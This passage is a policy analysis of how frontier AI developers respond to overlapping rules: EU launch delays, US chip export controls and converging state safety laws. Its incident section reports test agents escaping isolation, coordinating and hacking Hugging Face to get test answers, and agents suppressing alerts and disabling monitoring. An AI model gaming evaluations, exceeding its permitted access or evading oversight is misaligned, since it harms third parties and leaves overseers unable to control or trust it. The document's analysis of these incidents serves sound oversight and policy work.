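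Leniency seems to have done harm. In states where local examiners were especially mild compared with federal ones, more banks failed, and banks had repaid less of the government aid they received in the financial crisis. Among individual banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between federal and state ratings was associated with a 40% higher chance of later getting into serious trouble. Agarwal and colleagues caution that this part of their evidence is a correlation. The rotation determined when each examiner came, but nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random.

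Of the explanations the study tested for state examiners' leniency, local unemployment had the largest effect. When unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings grew by about half, which suggests that state officials were protecting local jobs and lending just when banks most needed attention. States that spent less on training were also more lenient. The study found no sign that corruption was responsible. It also found no sign that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of a job, and states whose examiners moved into finance more often were stricter.

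Before the rotation, federal and state regulators had supervised many of these banks at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks, before and after the change, with similar banks whose supervision stayed the same. Under the rotation, banks got better ratings, had lower running costs and reported fewer bad loans, while their capital fell slightly. The savings on duplicate inspections therefore came with weaker supervision, probably because a bank no longer had to satisfy the stricter examiner every time.

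The banks in the rotation were mostly small and healthy, with average assets of roughly $100 million to $160 million in 1996, and they left the programme if their rating fell below 2. Examiners also had decades of experience judging a bank's loans and capital. Supervisors of frontier AI may lack a reliable way to measure danger, in which case two of them could inspect a company together and both miss the same problem.

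## Where AI developers have delayed, withheld or moved

AI developers can choose which countries get a product and when, whereas the banks in that study could not choose their examiners. Meta, Apple, Google and OpenAI have all held products back from Europe since 2023. When they gave a reason, they mostly cited privacy or competition law. There is little sign so far that AI safety rules have kept a product out of a market or made a developer move.

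### The record since 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training ChatGPT on that data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

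Two more companies then delayed EU launches because of the Irish data protection authority, which leads EU privacy oversight of many US technology companies. Google postponed the launch of its chatbot Bard because the authority wanted more information about privacy. Meta paused the launch of its assistant, Meta AI, in June 2024, when the authority asked it not to train on Europeans' public posts. A month later Meta said it would not release its new image-reading Llama models in the EU, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It still planned to release them in Britain, whose privacy law is almost the same, so its complaint was partly about how EU authorities apply the law.

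Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet all launched in autumn 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*). All three are assistants that keep working when the user is away. Muse reached the EU later, in December (Giret, 2026, *Meta's New Muse AI Agent is Now Available in the EU*).

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Company's reason | Law concerned |
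|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Nov 2022 | Blocked in Italy, 31 Mar to 28 Apr 2023 | Order from the Italian authority | Privacy |
| Bard (Google) | Mar 2023 | Jul 2023 | Talks with privacy regulators | Privacy |
| Meta AI | Sep 2023 | Mar 2025 | Request from the Irish authority | Privacy |
| Llama models that read images (Meta) | Sep 2024 | Licence excludes people and companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation | Privacy |
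| Apple Intelligence | Oct 2024 | Mar 2025 on iPhones | Digital Markets Act | Competition |
| Sora video generator (OpenAI) | Dec 2024 | Feb 2025 | No specific law | Unclear |
| Live Translation (Apple) | Sep 2025 | Dec 2025 | Digital Markets Act | Competition |
| ChatGPT Health (OpenAI) | Jan 2026 | Not released | Local regulations | Privacy or medical |
| Gemini Spark (Google) | By Jul 2026 | Not released by Sep 2026 | None given | Unclear |
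| Muse (Meta) | 8 Sep 2026 | Dec 2026 | Not known | Unclear |
| Siri AI (Apple) | Autumn 2026 | Macs and headsets only | Digital Markets Act | Competition |
| Dots (OpenAI) | 29 Sep 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 for consumers | Not known | Unclear |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | 21 Oct 2026 | Not for consumers by 3 Dec 2026 | Not known | Unclear |

Privacy law was the main issue in four of these 13 cases, and competition law in three. The ChatGPT Health case involves privacy law, medical device law or both, and the relevant law in the other five is unclear. AI safety rules were not clearly the main issue in any of the 13.

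The AI Act is unlikely to be a hidden cause in the unclear cases. Its safety duties apply to a model, whoever uses it. *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (Le Recul, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots without access for individual Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but gave Business Premium accounts access everywhere. A safety duty on the model would have applied to both groups. Privacy law explains the difference better, because a business customer takes on much of the legal responsibility for the data its staff enter. *오픈AI 챗GPT Dots, 유럽 소비자에게 처음 열렸지만 결제 기능은 미국에 묶였다* (송, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened a new privacy centre when it admitted European consumers, but kept the payment feature for the United States.

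In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. This was the nearest thing to a protest against the safety rules, but Meta stayed in the European market and launched Muse there the following year.

The best figure for how common delays are comes from a study by the research organisation GovAI. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports that 11% of advanced language model releases came to Europe later than to the United States or not at all, and that the study attributes this to data protection rules.

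### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's dispute with the European Commission is the best documented of the 2026 cases, because both sides have publicly explained their positions. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. If Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, can read messages and carry out tasks in other apps on an iPhone, rival assistants must be able to do the same.

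Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that giving other assistants the same access as Siri AI would be dangerous, because attackers can hijack an AI system to steal passwords and photos or change a user's files. Apple designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants would reach the same features. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while phasing in the intermediary over 18 months, and the European Commission refused.

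A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026).

The two accounts are compatible. Apple wanted a period in which Siri AI would have access that its rivals lacked, and the law doesn't allow that. The security worry is reasonable, since nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent reliably ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page or an email. But Siri AI has the same problem, and Apple gains commercially from any delay in opening the iPhone to rivals. A competition authority therefore has to decide how much access an AI agent can safely have.

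Apple offers Siri AI in the EU on Macs and its Vision headset, but not on iPhones or iPads. The gap follows competition law, because the Commission applies the DMA's platform rules to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to those of the Mac or the headset. The AI Act would apply equally to all four devices.

### What a stated reason is worth

A company that wants to change a law has a reason to blame that law for a delay. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (Van Genabith, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, who specialises in Apple, sees the Siri delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission. Critics had reached the same conclusion in June, according to *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026).

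Apple may also have had less to lose than its announcement implied. MobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) points out that Siri AI was still in testing in November and did not yet support German. It argues that Apple could have launched in the EU without some features, as Google does with Gemini. *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) reports that Siri AI is also missing in China, where the DMA does not apply.

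Apple's tone changed during the talks. In June it accused regulators of refusing to engage constructively. By October, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026) reported a new sentence in Apple's small print in which the company said it was working constructively with the EU, although it still wasn't selling its new HomeView home display there. None of this proves that Apple invented the legal problem, since the DMA does create an obligation that Apple would rather avoid, but publicity about missing features is one way to bargain over that obligation.

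Google gave no reason for withholding Gemini Spark, an agent that can use a person's browser and saved passwords to run errands such as starting a flight booking. The DMA could again be part of the reason. In July 2026 the Commission gave Google a year to let rival assistants use Android on the same terms as Gemini, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Google took Spark to more than 160 countries that month, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. The DMA can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't apply in the last three.

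### Withholding a product

Holding back a product is by far the best-documented way AI developers respond to a burdensome rule, and it is usually temporary. Eight of the 13 restrictions in the table have ended. Seven of those lasted about five months or less, and the eighth, on Meta AI, lasted 18 months.

Withholding a single feature also costs a developer little. In the terms of the worked example, the developer keeps that feature out of market B and continues to sell everything else there. Constantin notes that Europeans pay the same prices as Americans for Google's AI subscriptions but don't get the feature Google uses to advertise them. As long as few customers cancel, Google loses little by waiting.

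Like the crypto exchanges' exits from New York, this is withdrawal rather than regulatory arbitrage. It becomes arbitrage if the company launches first in the country with the weakest rules and uses the revenue and experience to get ahead of more careful rivals. A delay can also protect users. Europeans, who waited two months for Dots, avoided any faults OpenAI fixed in that time and got an agent with better privacy controls. But they went without a useful product in the meantime, and users elsewhere ran into the faults first.

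### Moving the company

No frontier developer has moved its headquarters to escape an AI safety law. The best-known threat to leave a market came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2023 he said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

OpenAI has since expanded in Europe. *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026) reports that the latest expansion brings the company's planned hiring in Ireland to 450 people. The expansion came two months after the Commission gained the power to fine model developers. But an applied lab mostly helps customers use existing models, so the jobs are better evidence that OpenAI values European customers than that it likes Europe's rules on training models.

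Smaller companies have moved for other reasons. Manus, which was founded in China, builds AI agents on other companies' models, so it isn't a frontier developer. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, apparently because US limits on technology and investment made it hard to grow as a Chinese company. The move didn't put Manus entirely outside Chinese law. After Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules.

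### Moving the computing

Chinese developers are the clearest case of moving computing to get around a rule, although the rule is US export law rather than a safety law. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese developer can avoid this requirement by renting the same chips in a data centre outside China, for example in Malaysia, and using them over the internet.

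Some Chinese AI companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). The US had required a licence for such purchases since 2023, but after the Trump administration dropped a broader chip rule in May 2025, companies began to doubt that the requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, confirmed that it was still in force.

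That still left renting. BIS dealt with it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In announcing it, BIS (2026) gave its purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The rule applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, and knows that they will go into a data centre serving certain customers.
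2. The customers are companies with their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The location of the ultimate parent also counts, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.
3. The supplier needs a licence if those customers get more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power.
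4. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
5. A data centre that already provided this much computing must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face possible restrictions on future exports.

An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with a similar rating. A training run a little over a third of that size would now require a licence.

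Suppose a Malaysian data centre wants to buy 1,000 H100s and rent them to a laboratory in Beijing. The chips add up to 15.8 million units, which is above the threshold, so their supplier needs a licence. If the laboratory instead rents 500 chips at each of two unconnected sites, it stays below the threshold at both. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because chips have to exchange data constantly during training, but it would work well for answering users' questions. The rule is therefore likely to restrict the training of new Chinese models more than the use of existing ones.

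A Chinese developer that rents computing abroad is still subject to safety rules. It must file its model with the Chinese authorities before offering it to the public in China, and the AI Act applies if it has users in Europe. There is no good evidence that US developers have moved their training to escape a safety law. Moving would gain them little under the AI Act, except possibly on copyright.

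### Changing the form of release

A developer can also stay in a jurisdiction and change how it releases its models. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, points out that the AI Act's open-source exemption rewards this split.

The exemption frees developers of open models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer can therefore reduce its paperwork by opening a weaker model, but would gain nothing from the exemption by opening its most capable one. The US framework of August 2026 exempts US open-weight models from review however capable they are.

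Meta's decision fits both sets of rules, but it also makes commercial sense without them. Giving away a weaker model attracts software developers, and keeping the stronger one closed protects its value. Meta had released open models for years before either exemption existed. Showing that the law changed Meta's decision would require an internal document, or a model that Meta opened only after a rule changed.

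Releasing a model only to selected partners avoids few of the rules for public launches. Under California's act, a model is deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 because of its hacking capabilities, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, so neither release is good evidence of regulatory arbitrage.

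### The warning that strict rules drive developers abroad

Industry leaders and politicians have warned since 2023 that strict regulation will send AI development elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many of these warnings. OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

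The most explicit warning about relocation comes from a 2025 discussion of electricity supply for data centres, in which Anthropic wrote that "U.S. developers may be forced to relocate overseas". It also said that authoritarian governments were already courting American AI companies. This is evidence that a frontier developer might move for electricity, but much weaker evidence about whether one would move to avoid publishing a safety framework.

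Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the willingness to give up safety rules for the sake of the AI race. He argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions hold: that a lead gained through deregulation lasts, that regulation slows innovation considerably, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that drops its safety rules therefore takes on lasting risks for a short lead. This is a good reason not to expect deregulation to settle the race, but a lead of a few months can still matter. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put China about six months behind in January 2026. If a new model can find software flaws that earlier ones missed, six months gives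 defenders time to repair many of them. The new chip rule may also prolong the US lead. But that advantage would come from restricting a rival's computing power, so American developers could keep it while obeying stricter safety rules at home.

Abiri's evidence on the cost of regulation comes largely from environmental law. He cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. But an AI company can switch off its product in one country with a software update, which a steelmaker can't do, so environmental studies may underestimate how often AI companies withhold products. They are a better guide to whether companies relocate, since moving a frontier developer is slow and expensive, as it is for a steelmaker.

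On the third assumption, Abiri argues that deregulation would give hostile states and criminals more capable tools for cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, so each country's haste to deregulate would make the others less safe. He sees the same pressure in China, where draft rules would have required a licence for every generative AI service. The final version of July 2023 dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and filings. Fear of losing developers can therefore weaken safety rules even if no developer leaves.

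### What keeps a developer in place

Staff are probably the strongest tie keeping developers where they are. Most researchers who have trained frontier models live in a few places, especially the San Francisco Bay Area. If a company there moved abroad, its competitors could hire anyone who refused to go, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival.

Capital moves more easily. Investors from the Gulf states have put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic without requiring either company to move. But some of the largest investors are US technology companies that also supply the developers with chips or computing, so part of the money is tied to data centres.

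The need for computing power ties developers to the United States. Axios quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, as saying that no other country comes close in building data centres or producing chips. A developer can keep its headquarters in the United States and rent computing power abroad, and US export law favours this arrangement. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, but Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying companies with US headquarters. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Singapore, it could lose easy access to chips there.

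Export controls on model weights do less to keep a developer from moving. The same rule formally removed an export classification for weights that the Biden administration had created but the Trump administration never enforced. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

A government can influence companies it couldn't otherwise reach if they have customers in its territory. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and most of them live outside the United States. Little frontier training takes place in the EU, so a threat to move laboratories out of Europe is less effective than a threat to withhold products. But a company that withholds products for long loses European customers to its rivals, which may be why most of the delays have been short.

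US export controls could weaken this last tie. After the June order took Anthropic's models offline, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a single option, and Leicht told Axios that open Chinese models would make an attractive back-up for some uses. A developer in San Francisco can keep its staff, investors and chips but still lose foreign customers who no longer trust the US government to allow them access.

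## Whether overlapping rules lead to more safety work

Frontier developers have mostly kept their laboratories in place and delayed a few products, so they remain subject to the rules of several governments at once. Those rules could lead them to do more safety work or only to write more reports. Much depends on how far the rules differ, because a second regulator who asks for the same document adds little.

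### How the state laws came to resemble each other

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended that developers publish more about their models and that outsiders check their claims. It also called harmonisation between states critical to reducing the burden on developers. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto, requires developers to publish more but does not require outside checks.

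New York softened its law after the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law. After a stalemate, legislative leaders won back part of what she wanted to remove, according to City & State New York (2025). She signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

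| Step | What lawmakers dropped | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm; yearly audit; duty to be able to shut a model down; 72-hour incident reports | Summaries of risks from internal use; 15-day incident reports |
| New York, from the original act to the amended one | The same release ban; court orders against violations; fines of up to $10m and $30m | Summaries of risks from internal use; registration; a supervisory office that developers pay for |
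| Illinois, compared with New York | The demand for a framework "in detail" | Yearly audit; whistleblower protection |

New York also dropped some less conspicuous rules. The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it let the attorney general read the safety protocol with almost no redactions. It also covered some "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Because it defined large developers by their spending on computing, it would have covered a laboratory that spends $200 million on training and sells nothing. Under the amended act, such a laboratory has only the light duties of a smaller developer.

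A few changes went the other way. The original act covered harm to at least 100 people, while the amended one covers harm to more than 50. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and oversight among the areas where New York's law still adds to California's.

Illinois then made the common text stricter by including yearly outside audits, a step that Levi and colleagues call significant. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that lawmakers in both Illinois and New York were considering such audits, but New York left them out.

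Lawmakers in California and New York settled for weaker laws than they had first passed, but neither state had a frontier safety law before. Illinois started from that compromise and added to it. This looks more like states copying a text that a governor had already accepted than a race to the bottom. Illinois could also add an audit without much fear of losing developers, since lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

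### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

Most leading Western developers have accepted the EU's version of these duties. The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about two dozen companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

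xAI's partial signature suggests that safety was not the hardest part of the Code to accept. It must still comply with the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright, but has to show that it does so in another way. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe.

Signing the Code is weak evidence of extra safety work, because the Code drew on practices that several signatories already had. Anthropic, for example, had published a safety framework in 2023, so signing meant adding to an existing system. Companies that had never written a framework probably had more to do, but most of them don't train models powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

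### One framework for several governments

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly don't vary by region, which suggests that the companies don't apply a separate standard in each market. Each framework sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them, and none limits its main safeguards to users in California or Europe.

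The rules differ most clearly on harmful manipulation, such as using a model to change people's beliefs on a large scale. The EU's Code requires signatories to examine this risk, while the three state acts don't mention it.

| Company | Document | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Removed persuasion from the risks it tracks; relies on usage rules instead |
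| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation, applied everywhere |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Not among the main risks named at its launch |

Google added its manipulation threshold a few weeks after it signed the Code. It attributed the change to its own research, so the Code may not have been the reason, but the timing fits a Brussels effect. OpenAI removed manipulation from its public framework four months before it signed the Code, which requires it to assess manipulation for the AI Office. This is the best example of a commitment that a developer may keep for only one region. However, the regional difference is in who gets to read the assessment, and Europeans and Americans probably use the same model.

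Anthropic separates its documents by legal status instead of by region. It wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law, and says it also uses the document for similar duties in New York and the EU. Its older and more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

These documents are public, but developers send the EU's model reports to the AI Office in confidence, and those reports could contain tests that appear nowhere else. Even so, the frameworks fit the prediction from the worked example that a developer pays for tests and security once and has little to gain from leaving a market out.

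### What duplicate filing costs

Companies and trade groups often argue that a patchwork of state laws takes staff away from safety research. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes this concern about developers that operate nationally, and notes that New York's amendments narrowed the differences between the two laws. There is no good public estimate of what the state laws cost a frontier developer. A 2021 study for the European Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system at roughly €193,000 to €330,000, but that was for makers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, who face different duties.

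Duplication among the states appears to add little work, based on a rough count. Each state requires a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. From 2027 a large developer will send 12 summaries a year, but it can write four and send each to three offices. The duplicate work is eight extra submissions and two short registration forms, one of which is due only every second year. The company can publish a single framework for all three states and a single report for each new model.

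If all this work took 50 full-time staff at $400,000 each, a generous estimate, it would cost $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer and 0.2% for one with revenue of $10 billion. Most of the money would pay for writing the documents, which a company would have to do even if only one state required them.

The new duties also cost less than they seem to because developers were already doing much of the work. The California Legislature found in *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported enough.

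The argument is stronger for emergencies. The few engineers who understand a runaway agent are needed both to stop it and to explain it to officials. If several authorities ask different questions in the first three days, answering them takes time away from containing the agent. The authorities also compete with developers, and with each other, for the same experts. Since the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others was published, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI.

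### Models that never leave the company

Most of the rules take effect when a developer releases a model, but a developer can do harm before that. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

A recent incident showed how serious this can be. On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, as Arnold and Llerena recount. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could hack, and for the test its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

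The agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They were apparently trying to get the test's answers or find out how OpenAI would score it. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI linked it to its own test.

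OpenAI did not have to report any of this under California's frontier AI law. Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only other rule that might have applied covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes some behaviour during tests and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, which did not trigger the law either.

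New York's original act would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours. The act covered the critical failure of a developer's technical controls, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers might have disputed that the incident met the last condition.

The original act would also have been in force by then, because it was due to start in March 2026, 90 days after becoming law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, moved the start to January 2027 and replaced the definition of an incident with California's. By aligning its law with California's, New York lost a report it would probably have received four months after the law began.

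The table compares how far each set of rules reaches inside a company.

| Rules | Models used only internally | Report on the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| California | Framework must cover them; summary every three months | Not required, according to the state |
| New York's original act (never applied) | "Use" counted as deployment, except for development and testing | Probably within 72 hours |
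| New York from 2027 | As California | Probably not required |
| Illinois from 2027 | Summary every three months; framework and yearly audit only from 2028 | Probably not required |
| EU AI Act and Code | Covers the whole life of models meant for the EU market; mostly excludes purely internal ones | Possibly within five days |
| US federal review | Concerns models before release | No known duty |

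The EU entry is uncertain because the Code's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches applies even when no one is injured, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. These reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

The original New York act would also have counted everyday internal use, such as having a model write the company's code, as deployment, so its ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk would have applied inside the company. Testing was exempt, so the ban would not have covered the July experiment.

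### Whether more supervisors notice more

People often defend overlapping supervision by arguing that one authority can catch what another misses. The July attack is a poor example of this for the state AI laws, because the three states that will receive incident reports from January 2027 will define an incident in almost the same way. An attack that falls outside California's definition will generally fall outside the other two. The bank examiners described earlier found different problems because some applied the same rules more strictly than others, but an attack outside the states' definitions may never be reported to an examiner.

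Older laws turned out to be more useful. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, claims that don't depend on the frontier AI law. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had published only 27. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company at the end of September.

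If those figures are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. This supports giving supervisors different powers, because an authority that can demand records will see things that an authority waiting for reports would miss. But the figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and the two counts may be based on different definitions of losing control.

The suit could also produce a remedy that SB 53 lacks. The state is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The suit's fines are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

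Relying on such cases is risky because a company that expects a prosecutor to quote its safety research has a reason to publish less of it. Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Mandatory reporting weakens the incentive to publish less, since the company must tell the authorities anyway and all three state acts keep incident reports confidential.

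Illinois's auditors may find problems that the other authorities miss. They will check whether a company follows its own rules on internal use, including its plans for models that get around oversight. But under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the audit covers only the section on frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so auditors need not check whether a company reported every incident it should have.

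### Whether companies promise less

California's law penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, but California State Assembly analysts noted that the law sets no particular standard for the commitments in that framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to make few commitments and word them loosely.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, shows why loose wording helps developers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore state law, by releasing the model without the safeguards it had promised for high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in tests, but also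 that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

OpenAI may well have meant that from the start. But the dispute was over the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written, and OpenAI had also run the tests. A more precise promise would have been easier to enforce and so riskier to make. New York's requirement to describe each safeguard "in detail" should make vague wording a little harder to defend from 2027. OpenAI's published framework and safety report were still useful, since an outside group could not have made the accusation without them.

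In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would consider delaying mainly if it was ahead of its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The revision also added regular public risk reports, some with outside review. Dropping the unilateral commitment looks at first like stronger evidence that enforcement weakens promises.

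Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for removing the pause. It argued that the world might not be any safer if it stopped while less careful companies carried on. That explanation is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to keep developing. The law probably wasn't the cause, because the pause was in Anthropic's voluntary policy and not in the framework it had written for California two months earlier. For the same reason, removing the pause probably broke no rule.

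However, companies may keep the two documents separate because of enforcement, since they can more easily withdraw their boldest promises if those are not in the binding document. The law limits this a little by forbidding materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. A company could therefore break the law by claiming to follow a voluntary policy that it ignores, but not by openly changing the policy.

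Other retreats happened before any of these laws existed. In April 2025, five months before California passed SB 53, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine AI companies, warns that many of them are quietly retreating from safety commitments, KQED reports. Competition can explain the retreats before and after 2026, but enforcement can explain only the later ones.

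In one case, a written threshold seems to have worked. In August 2026 OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. According to Fortune (2026), the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a strong reason to be careful anyway, but once a company has announced that a model has crossed a threshold, ignoring its own framework becomes legally risky as well as embarrassing.

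Companies' self-written promises therefore probably become more alike when they are enforceable. Careful companies have a reason to put less in the binding document, while a company that had no framework must now publish one and follow it. Whether this improves safety overall depends on which companies cause the accidents, and the July attack came from a company that had published a framework for years.

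### Whether official approval rewards good relations

When officials can decide case by case whether to allow a model, its developer may gain more from pleasing them than from making the model safer. The federal decisions of June 2026 are mixed evidence for this. OpenAI cooperated and soon had its full launch, but Anthropic had also cooperated, and officials still forced its models offline. Two cases are too few to distinguish the effect of good relations from that of the officials' view of each model, especially while the criteria are secret.

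Both companies also did technical work to satisfy the officials. Anthropic trained a new filter, and OpenAI's chief executive said the company had made many changes during the talks. So discretionary approval can lead to more safety work, but that work addresses whatever worries the officials at the time. In June, they were worried about users getting past a public model's safeguards.

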